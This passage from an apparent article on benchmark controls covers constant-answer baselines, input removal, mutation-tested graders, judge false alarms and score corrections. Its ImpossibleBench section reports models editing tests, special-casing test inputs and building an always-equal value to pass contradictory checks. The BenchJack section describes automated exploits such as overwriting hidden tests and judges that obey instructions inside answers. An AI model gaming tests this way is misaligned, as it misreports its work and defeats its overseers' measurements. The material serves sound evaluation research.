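Without such a rule, several results would have looked good. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the compressed model scored 62.7% by always giving the same answer. It did the same on two other tests and scored 65.7% and 69.7%. The uncompressed model got the same scores as the compressed one on all three tests, so a direct comparison would have made compression look harmless.

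A constant answer can also produce a misleadingly low score. The compressed model got 23.0% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, because it answered "A" to 13,852 of 14,042 questions. Such a score doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or just can't express a choice by letter. Malik and colleagues therefore switched to comparing how probable the model finds the full text of each option. But on MMLU, the uncompressed model scored only 27.0% with this method, compared with 44.7% when answering by letter. The new method thus failed a positive control, and its MMLU scores provide little evidence of what compression destroyed. A separate test, which used a simple classifier to predict the correct answers from each model's internal states, provides better evidence. The classifier reached 43.8% for the uncompressed model and 26.2% for the compressed one,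 close to chance.

### A model that nearly always answers yes

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) designed a test that exposes models that always give the same answer. Its 14,320 questions are about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Ana will probably come, is it true that she might come? The correct answer is yes. The reverse inference, from "might" to "probably", doesn't follow, so the correct answer there is no. Each inference also appears in a negated form ("is it false that…"), which reverses the correct answer, so a model that always answers yes should score about 50%.

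The small model Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8%. Splitting the questions by type shows how it got there:

| | Correct answer | Accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference, plain question | yes | 99.7% |
| Invalid inference, negated question | yes | 87.8% |
| Valid inference, negated question | no | 16.0% |
| Invalid inference, plain question | no | 3.0% |

The model was right on about 94% of the questions where the answer is yes and 9.5% of those where it is no, so its balanced accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance. Hasan and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. Only 9 of their 29 models exceeded 50% on it. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5%, compared with 81.8% on ordinary accuracy. Balanced answers don't guarantee accuracy either, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly favored yes or no but was right only 46.3% of the time.

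Two features of the test may have lowered the scores. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level where the model allowed it, so the scores are for quick answers. Some negated questions are also ambiguous in ordinary English. "Does it not follow that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, and accuracy on that form fell to 29.2%. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because on the plain questions alone, 10 of the 29 models exceeded 50%, about as few as before.

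Scoring agents by the lower of two accuracies would also suit tests like τ-bench's airline tasks. One accuracy would cover requests that need action and the other requests that need none, so an agent that does nothing would score zero.

### Removing something the task depends on

A model can beat every constant answer without doing the task. It may have picked up a clue in the wording or remembered the question from its training data. To test for this, the evaluator removes something the task is supposed to depend on and runs the model again. In a reading test, the evaluator could remove the passage, or remove the question as well and leave only the answer options. The score should fall to the floor. If it stays higher, the remaining text is enough to answer some of the questions.

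τ-bench includes a test of this kind for text. *τ-bench* reports what happened when the policy document was missing from the agent's instructions:

| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the policy document, GPT-4o lost little on the retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. Its retail score is therefore weak evidence that it can follow a policy document. On the airline tasks, it lost about two-thirds of its score, so it was using the policy at least some of the time. GPT-3.5 lost little on the airline tasks because its score was already very low with the policy. The paper concludes that it couldn't handle the complex airline rules.

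GPT-4o scored 10.8% without the policy, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored 38%, so GPT-4o probably changed bookings that it should have left alone. Removing an input can lower an agent's score below that of doing nothing if the agent then acts on wrong assumptions.

For images, *MIRAGE* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual benchmarks with and without the pictures. It defines a ratio:

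mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

For every combination of model and benchmark, the mirage-score was above 0.5, meaning that accuracy without images was more than half the accuracy with them. For example, a model that scored 80% with images must have scored more than 40% without them.

That is a striking result, but the mirage-score doesn't take guessing into account. Suppose a model scores 50% without images and 80% with them on a four-option test. Its mirage-score is 0.625. Another model scores 25% without images and 40% with them, which gives the same 0.625, although 25% is pure chance and its text-only answers contain no useful information. Subtracting chance from both accuracies separates the two cases:

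adjusted score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

The first model now gets 25/55, or about 0.45, and the second gets zero. *MIRAGE* suggests that most questions in these benchmarks can be answered from the text alone. The ratios by themselves don't establish that, because some of the correct answers given without images must be lucky guesses.

Evaluators also need to tell the model to answer even though the image is missing. Otherwise, the model may reply that it can't see a picture and get no points, which makes the benchmark look sound even if the wording of its questions gives the answers away.

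Evaluators usually fix this by rewriting or removing the questions that models can answer without the image. Removing every question that a model gets right once would discard many good questions, because a guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right by luck. Evaluators can instead ask each question three times, shuffling the options each time, and remove only those the model answers correctly every time. Lucky guesses would then lead them to remove only about 1 in 64 questions. If the questions have to stay, the score without images should replace chance as the floor.

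### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

The remaining control gives the model a complete task but makes the test contradict the instructions. In the orders.csv example, the instructions would still require each total to equal quantity times price, but the test would require a total of 11 dollars for two items at 5 dollars each. A model that follows the instructions writes 10 and fails, so honest work should score zero.

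*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built such tasks from two coding benchmarks, using 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered each task's tests in two ways. In the one-off version, it changed a single expected result, so a function that should return 4, for example, has to return 5. In the conflicting version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

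An altered test is useless if correct code still passes it. Zhong and colleagues ran the original patch and an empty patch on each altered SWE-bench task, and kept the task only if both failed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for the LiveCodeBench tasks because those have no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the test files and had up to 10 submissions, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Newer models also vary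 widely, by a different measure. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports rule violations in 36 of 49 passes on SWE-bench Pro for Claude Fable 5 and in none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra.

A high score on ImpossibleBench is a bad result, because correct code fails the tests. Some models edited the test. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected value, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, which satisfied two contradictory checks. These tricks take programming skill, but they don't fix the bug the task describes. The pass rate measures how often a model breaks the rules when honest work can't succeed, so it can't simply be subtracted from the model's score on the original tasks, where correct code can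 pass.

The one-off tasks leave some room for doubt, because bug reports are often vague and a developer might reasonably treat a test as the more precise statement of what the software should do. A model that follows the altered test may have made the same judgment, although its instructions ruled this out. The conflicting tasks don't have this problem, since no sensible reading makes a function return two different results for the same input. An honest solution might also happen to pass an altered test, even though the original patch fails. This was probably rare, because the pass rate dropped to nearly zero when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents.

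The results depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, which told the model to stop if it found a faulty test. The strict instructions had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. There, letting models flag a task for human attention and quit lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Opus 4.1.

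The safest way to keep models from exploiting the tests in an ordinary coding benchmark is to hide them, but this also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only and restoring the original test files before grading avoids most of that loss. This works well against models that mainly edit tests, as Opus 4.1 did, but it doesn't stop a model from writing code that recognizes the test.

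## Testing whether the controls would notice a fault

Controls can give the right results because the evaluation works, or because none of them tests the broken part. To find out which, an evaluator can put a fault into the evaluation, rerun the controls and see whether any result changes. Programmers have judged software tests this way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing.

### Planting faults in a grader

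The test script for orders.csv checks the total in every row. An evaluator makes four faulty copies of it. The first looks for a file that doesn't exist, the second approves everything, the third accepts totals that are off by up to a dollar, and the fourth checks only the row that had the error. As before, the reference solution exposes the first fault and the do-nothing agent exposes the second. Both controls give the expected result on the other two copies, so they miss those faults.

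Each missed fault suggests a control to add. A submission with a total of 10.50 dollars must fail, but the third copy would pass it. A submission that repairs the bad row and damages another must also fail, but the fourth copy would pass it. With these two additions, the controls detect all four faults.

Some changes make no difference. A script that checks the rows from bottom to top gives the same verdicts as before, so no control could detect the change, and it shouldn't count against them:

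detection rate = planted faults that at least one control detects / planted faults that change at least one verdict

This rate can be low even when every test passes. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, examined a program that checks packages of experimental results and rejects those whose numbers are inconsistent. Hill deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements in the code that could reject a package. For 75 of them, all the tests still passed. Hill had also built 16 corrupted packages to prove that the program could reject bad ones, but they revealed only 10 of the deletions.

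Fixing the four defects that Hill had found by hand barely helped. The tests detected 37 of 112 deletions before the fixes and 39 of 119 after. Writing a test for each uncovered rejection raised this to 112 of 119. That second gain was partly guaranteed, because the new tests targeted the same deletions used for scoring, and all these figures come from one program that Hill wrote and measured alone. Still, they show that a handful of corrupted examples may cover few of a program's rejections.

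### Eight checks and seven kinds of defect

Chen planted defects in three graders. Two are for τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and share their scoring code, and the third is for a small synthetic domain. τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution itself to work out the correct final state of a database, so a bug can make it alter the data it is grading. Five of Chen's eight checks test for this kind of damage and for verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and the other three are controls with known answers.

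| Check | What must hold | Detections no other check made |
|---|---|---|
| State check 1 | Grading leaves the final state unchanged | 0 |
| State check 2 | Grading an attempt twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state | 0 |
| State check 3 | The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which attempts are graded | 9 |
| State check 4 | If grading crashes, the grader restores the state and reports the error | 6 |
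| State check 5 | After the session ends, the database is as the agent left it, with no actions added | 0 |
| Control 1 | An attempt that does nothing, or only states the required answers, fails | 15 |
| Control 2 | The reference solution passes | 0 |
| Control 3 | An accepted alternative spelling of an answer passes | 5 |

The planted defects fell into seven classes. In three, the grader did not reset properly: it never restored the database, restored it only when grading succeeded, or did not restore the record of the agent's actions. In the other four, the grader's verdict depended on earlier attempts, or it passed everything, ignored the database, or accepted only one exact spelling of an answer.

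Chen wrote 21 versions of these defects and planted each in all three graders, which gave 63 combinations. Probes could distinguish 57 of these from the working grader, and the checks detected 54 of those 57. The checks also flagged two of the six combinations that the probes couldn't distinguish, for a total of 56 out of 63. They did not flag the working grader.

The three misses were the same faulty version of each grader, in which the grader suppresses an internal error. State check 4 was meant to find this fault by looking at what happens when grading crashes, but the faulty grader hides the crash, so the check recorded "not applicable". Evaluators should therefore investigate a "not applicable" result before they count it as a pass. A summary by class would not have shown these misses, because the checks detected other versions of the same class in every grader.

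Four checks were each needed to catch at least one defect. The reference solution wasn't one of them, but that is a poor reason to drop it, because the seven defect classes don't include a grader that rejects everything, which is the fault a reference solution is best at finding. Chen wrote both the checks and the defects, so 54 out of 57 describes how well the checks match those defects and doesn't predict how many unknown faults they would find.

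Chen tried the method on a second, independently built benchmark but couldn't measure a detection rate there. The method needs a reference solution to submit, and the logs didn't contain enough information to reconstruct a correct final state.

### A database fault that inflated scores

The audit also found a real defect. Suppose a customer asks τ-bench's retail agent to exchange a lamp, and the agent ends the conversation without doing so. The grader records the state of the database, resets the database, carries out the exchange to produce the correct state, and compares the two states. They differ, so it correctly fails the attempt. But it never restores the database, which now shows the exchange as complete.

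τ-bench's own runner is unaffected. It uses the verdict the grader returned, which is correct, and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness graded each attempt separately after the session had ended. By then, the database held the reference solution's work, and the harness gave the agent credit for it. Chen describes this as an integration failure: the side effect is in τ-bench's code, and the second reading was in Chen's own.

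The harness had recorded 4,320 attempts at 30 retail tasks by four agents. Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result of each attempt with the correct state. Chen couldn't rerun the agents under the same conditions because the provider offers neither fixed model versions nor repeatable sampling. As a control for the replay, Chen used 137 attempts in which the agent had reached the step limit. Those sessions never ended in the way that triggers the fault, so their original verdicts were correct. The replay reproduced all 137 verdicts, as well as all 33,402 recorded tool responses, character for character.

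Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Of the 4,320 attempts, 1,244 lost their pass and none gained one. The agents didn't all lose the same amount:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third after the correction. Its original lead of 0.3 points over Qwen3.7-Plus was well within chance, but its corrected score was 8.8 points behind (95% interval: 2.0 to 15.6). The two leading Qwen models are too close to separate. The fault therefore changed which agents were in the leading group, and subtracting the average inflation of 29 points from every score wouldn't have fixed that.

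A do-nothing agent would have revealed the fault only if it ended the conversation. Chen built an agent that changes nothing and says goodbye, and the faulty harness passed it on the database comparison. An agent that never ended the conversation wouldn't have triggered the fault, just as the 137 attempts that reached the step limit didn't. On tasks that require a change, it would have correctly scored zero while the models received passes they hadn't earned. A do-nothing control should therefore end its session the way a model does and go through every later grading step.

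Two simple checks would have found the fault without running a model: grading a finished attempt twice, and comparing the database before and after grading. Chen recommends running both automatically whenever the harness changes.

### Full marks for agents that interfere with the test

A do-nothing agent also leaves the test files alone, so its score of zero doesn't show what an agent could gain by tampering with them. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without completing any of the tasks. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the password didn't prevent changes to the files inside.

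*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that automates the search for such weaknesses. BenchJack directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades its tasks, list possible flaws, and write a program that gets the highest score it can without solving any tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

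BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten popular benchmarks and scored nearly perfectly on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection where the exploit worked on less than 90% of the tasks.

The audit listed 219 flaws in eight classes. Three classes concern poor separation, where the agent shares an environment with the grader, can reach the answers, or has more permissions than the task needs. In another three, the grader runs code the agent supplied, accepts results the agent could have altered, or uses a judging model that follows instructions in the answer it is judging. The remaining two are loose text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and one weakness in the shared grading setup can be enough for full marks,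 so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much of the score is at risk.

These scores show what a determined attacker could get, but they don't measure how much of any model's published score came from exploits, which could be none. ImpossibleBench showed that some models do tamper with tests when they can, so the records of actual runs need to be checked for exploits.

Repairs worked well on benchmarks that already separated the agent from the grader. After one round, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. Wang and colleagues then let BenchJack search again, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that remained highly exploitable. Rerunning only the original exploits would have made these repairs look successful.

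On the four benchmarks that held up best, Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Zero means BenchJack found no further exploits, though a different attacker might.

### Wrong answers that look right

An honest but incorrect attempt can also pass because the tests miss its mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe a case from SWE-bench in which seaborn, a plotting library, had to ignore missing values when fitting a curve. The tests only covered points with both coordinates missing. One accepted patch dropped missing values from the x and y lists separately, so if one point lacked its x value and another its y value, the patch would pair coordinates from different points. The original code fails the tests and the developers'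 fix passes, so neither of the usual controls reveals this gap in the tests.

KernelBench, which has been studied in more detail, asks models to write kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor, and compares their output with that of a standard implementation on random inputs. The inputs vary in their values but not in their dimensions or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write further tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on a published collection of AI-written kernels. The share of kernels that KernelBench counted as correct was about 31 percentage points too high.

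In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in correct KernelBench kernels for 188 problems. They applied fixed rules that changed one thing at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or removing a step that makes parallel threads wait for each other. This produced 10,303 altered kernels, many of which either didn't compile or behaved exactly like the original. Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they had found a valid input on which the kernel gave a wrong result, which left 7,384.

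The official check, with five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. Counting every kernel that behaved differently from the original, including those for which no valid input had produced a failure, would raise the figure to 25.7%. The average hides large differences:

| Kind of fault | Planted faults counted | Missed by the official check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% |
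| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Logic, such as how ties are broken | 858 | 14.9% |
| Edges of the data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Coordination between threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Numerical precision | 271 | 78.6% |

An evaluator who planted only arithmetic faults would have concluded that the check works well. These percentages can't be compared with the 31 points, which concern mistakes that models actually made.

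Precision faults escape because the check has to tolerate small rounding differences. It accepts an output value if

|submitted value − reference value| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference value|

One problem uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average fraction is about 0.0000025. The allowed error is 0.01, roughly 4,000 times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every official trial.

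The official inputs lie between 0 and 1, but some kernels are supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. A kernel that skips this step still gives the right answer every time, because it never receives a negative number. Testing it on more random inputs from the same range wouldn't reveal the fault.

Testing with more extreme inputs can detect more faults, but it can also make correct kernels fail. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently, and with very large inputs of mixed sign the difference can exceed the tolerance. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published testing recipe that uses such inputs. Their reconstruction detected 86.2% of the faults in a slightly larger set but rejected correct kernels 107 times. The recipe's code isn't public, so the original may behave somewhat differently.

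A better method is to choose inputs according to which planted faults they detect. One ordinary random input and one chosen input per problem detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. That comparison favors the chosen inputs, since Du and colleagues selected them using the same faults. When they selected inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the detection rate was still 94.8%.

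Two larger problems in KernelBench failed a positive control because the official solution's result at normal precision differed from its high-precision result by more than the tolerance. A pass or fail on those problems is therefore weak evidence of whether a model's submission is correct.

Planted faults are usually simpler than real ones. As a rough check, Du and colleagues had a language model write optimized kernels for 60 problems. Three of the kernels were wrong. One didn't compile, and the other two had mistakes of kinds already in the table. That is encouraging, but three failures are far too few to show that the planted faults cover what models get wrong.

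### Known-bad answers for judging models

When a language model does the grading, the evaluator can plant defects in the answers instead of in the grader's code. The model grades a good answer and a copy with one known defect, and it should give the copy a lower score.

*Mubric* (2026) uses this comparison to improve rubrics, the written criteria a judging model applies. In one example, the task was to write a web form that leads to a result page. The defective version had the form and the result page but displayed the wrong page after submission. The good and defective versions both scored 100 under the initial rubric. After the rubric was revised to require the judge to check what the code does, the good version still scored 100 and the defective one dropped to 88.46.

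*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), a study of models that review software design diagrams, warns that planted defects that are easy to find can make a judge look better than it is. A judge can also raise its detection rate by listing many possible problems, because one of them is likely to match the planted defect. To expose this, the evaluator has to include good answers and count the false alarms.

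MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tests its automated judges on both. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as false facts or cut-off responses. In an earlier review, a second model did not confirm 94% of about 140,000 reported failures. An update to one judge's underlying model once lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the product.

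To reduce false alarms, the company loosened its rubrics and had many judges examine an answer up to five times, reporting a failure only if every run agreed. These changes can also hide real failures. If a judge detects a kind of failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs will detect it only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but it needs measuring.

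Rohlfs and colleagues tested judges on 570 artificial answers that should always fail. Language models generated candidates with an unmistakable violation, and people reviewed each one and discarded borderline cases. The revised judges marked all 570 as failures. On a separate set of 2,482 mostly acceptable answers, the number of reported failures fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. The second set is essential because a judge that failed every answer would also score perfectly on the first.

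The perfect score covers only blatant failures. Some judges graded as few as 12 bad answers, which puts the 95% lower bound on their detection rate at 73.5%. Some judge models also wrote bad answers, which may have made the failures easier for them to recognize. A harder set would add answers with a single subtle defect, as *Mubric* does.

### Scripted agents with known faults

An evaluation can mislead even when the grader judges every answer correctly, if the final score rewards the wrong behavior. To test for this, an evaluator can write simple agents that each behave badly in a known way and check whether their scores differ from a good agent's.

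*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) tested the controls for a proposed evaluation of agents that help banks check their credit-scoring models. A bank's ordinary automated tests already find some of the faults in these models, so an agent can look useful by repeating their results. The trial used six versions of an invented scoring model, with five faults among them. The automated tests reported three of the faults, and the agent's job was to add to those results.

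| Scripted agent | Versions judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the automated tests | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | none |
| Repeats the automated tests' results | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | none |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
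| Believes the developers | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | accepted all 3 false claims |

The two simple scores are the same for all four flawed agents, and an agent that found nothing new gets credit for 60% of the faults. Counting only new faults and recording each type of error separately distinguishes all five agents. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added one of the missing checks to the automated tests, the scores of the agent that repeats the tests' results rose to 5 of 6 versions and 4 of 5 faults, although its script hadn't changed and its count of new faults stayed at zero.

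These results test the scoring method only. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the agents and the rules for judging them, and no language model took part.

Earlier versions of the same evaluation passed all of their own checks (15 of 15, then 41 of 41, then 62 of 62), but reviews later found nine defects in them. One defect was that the miss rate excluded missing or invalid answers. An agent that found one of two faults and submitted an unusable answer about the other would have had a miss rate of zero instead of 50%.

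Ahmadi Achachlouei then recreated the nine defects in 16 faulty copies, and the current checks reject all of them. Three of the copies had passed until the author wrote checks aimed at them, so this result shows that these defects won't return unnoticed but is little evidence that the checks would detect a new one. The current checks still miss hints at the answer if the wording is new. Three reworded hints, including a change log that mentions a "superseded parameter table", each passed all 64 checks. Finding hints like these takes a reviewer who reads the task materials.

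## Calculating what a perfect or zero control score is worth

When a grader makes mistakes, a model's score includes false passes as well as real successes. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the score. Controls provide estimates of these error rates, but the estimates are often wrong for the attempts that models make.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

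Let S be the observed score, a the model's true success rate, s the chance that a correct attempt passes and b the chance that a wrong one passes. The score consists of the correct attempts that pass and the wrong attempts that pass:

S = a·s + (1 − a)·b

Solving for the true success rate gives:

a = (S − b) / (s − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from a judging model.

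Suppose s = 0.90 and b = 0.10. A model with an observed score of 0.60 then has a true success rate of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, and one with an observed score of 0.12 has a true success rate of 0.02/0.80 = 0.025. The table shows the outcomes of 10,000 attempts by each model.

| | Observed score 0.60 | Observed score 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 6,250 | 250 |
| Correct attempts that pass | 5,625 | 225 |
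| Wrong attempts that pass | 375 | 975 |
| Share of passes that are false | 6% | 81% |

The grader is equally accurate in both columns, but most of the weaker model's passes are false because it makes so many wrong attempts. With these error rates, the observed score is too high for models with a true rate below 50% and too low for those above it. The two models' true success rates differ by 60 points, but their observed scores differ by only 48.

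*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when s and b are close. If s = 0.55 and b = 0.45, a one-point error in the observed score moves the corrected rate by ten points.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty. In a simplified form of their formula, n is the number of graded attempts, and m_s and m_b are the numbers of known correct and known wrong attempts used to estimate s and b:

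variance of a ≈ [S(1 − S)/n + a²·s(1 − s)/m_s + (1 − a)²·b(1 − b)/m_b] / (s − b)²

With 500 graded attempts and 100 known attempts of each kind, the weaker model's estimate of 2.5% has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the model may never succeed. Most of that uncertainty comes from b. Using 1,000 known wrong attempts would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, while adding known correct attempts would barely change it.

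### Why perfect controls can give the wrong error rates

If the reference solution passes every task and the do-nothing agent fails every task, the natural estimates are s = 1 and b = 0. The formula then returns the observed score unchanged, as if the grader made no mistakes. But these controls test the grader on only one correct answer and one wrong answer per task, and models produce many others.

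*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official grader of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with several wrong attempts per task. On 33 tasks, the grader rejected a do-nothing attempt but accepted some near misses, catching only about 53% of them. If all of a model's wrong attempts were near misses like these, b would be about 0.47, and an observed score of 0.60 would mean a true success rate of about 25%, even with s = 1. Real wrong attempts include obvious failures too, so the true b probably lies between zero and 0.47.

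Evaluators can get a better estimate from a sample of the model's own attempts that people have graded carefully. The sample needs the same kinds of correct and wrong attempts as the full test, but not the same proportion of correct ones, because the evaluator calculates s from the correct attempts and b from the wrong ones.

That makes it risky to reuse one model's error rates for another. A model that exploits weak tests has a higher b than one that makes honest mistakes, even with the same grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It uses a classifier with known error rates to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. The data used to measure those rates included no pairs of human reviews, so the study calls applying the rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

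### When false passes cluster in a few tasks

Even an accurate average b can give the wrong correction. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The grader passes everything on 10 of them and makes no mistakes on the other 90. The do-nothing agent passes those 10 tasks, so the evaluator sets b to 0.10. The reference solution passes all 100, so s = 1.

Two models each solve 50 of the 90 sound tasks. The first solves none of the 10 faulty tasks and the second solves all of them, but both get credit for all 10, so both score 0.60. The formula gives 0.50/0.90, or 55.6%, for both, although their true success rates across all 100 tasks are 50% and 60%.

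The formula requires the share of each model's wrong attempts that pass. That share is 10 of 50 for the first model and zero of 40 for the second, and neither matches the control's 10%. The 55.6% is both models' success rate on the 90 sound tasks. If the evaluator knows which tasks are faulty, excluding them and reporting 50 of 90 is clearer.

τ-bench's airline tasks show how badly the correction can fail. With the do-nothing agent's 38% as b and s = 1, GPT-4o's score of 35.2% would mean a true success rate of −4.5%, which is impossible. Doing nothing and changing the wrong booking are both wrong on many tasks, but the grader is much more likely to pass the first.

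An average can also hide an unusual weakness in a single task. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task on which a 134-line program with no simulation grid earned full marks. The program only evaluated solutions printed in the task's specification.

### What zero successes can rule out

The usual standard error of a pass rate p over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 0% or 100%. Intervals based on it then have no width, so *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) avoids them.

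The exact limit is easy to derive. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the pass rate were any higher, the model would have less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

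| Result | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 0 of 25 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| 0 of 89 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The same calculation works for perfect scores. If 89 of 89 attempts pass, the lower 95% limit on the pass rate is 0.05^(1/89), or 96.7%.

These limits assume that the evaluator chose n in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations, and notes that the 95% confidence level becomes approximate if someone applies the rule after every conversation. The count also has to restart when the mix of tasks changes.

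The true success rate can be higher than the pass rate because the grader may reject correct attempts. If the grader accepts a share s of correct attempts, the pass rate S is at least a·s, where a is the true success rate. Dividing the upper limit on S by s therefore gives an upper limit on a. After 0 passes in 89 attempts, that limit is 3.7% if s = 0.90 and 6.6% if s = 0.50. If s is unknown, a score of zero sets no limit on the true success rate.

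In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judging model found no faults in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. Elsewhere in the study, it had detected only about one in five kinds of fault, and its detection rate for individual conversation turns was unknown. The paper concludes that the zero can't set an upper limit on the true fault rate without independent human labels. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

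### Repeated attempts and separate tasks

A hundred failures can come from one attempt at each of 100 tasks or from 100 attempts at one task. The formula gives a limit of 3.0% in both cases. In the second case, the limit applies only to that task, and the model might solve every other task in the benchmark.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much this matters for the error of an average. They simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks of varying difficulty. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct value for a wider population of similar tasks was 7.3 points. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average is:

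variance = (variance between tasks)/M + (average variance within tasks)/(M × N)

More attempts shrink only the second term. They help an evaluator predict the model's score on a rerun of the same tasks, but not its score on different tasks.

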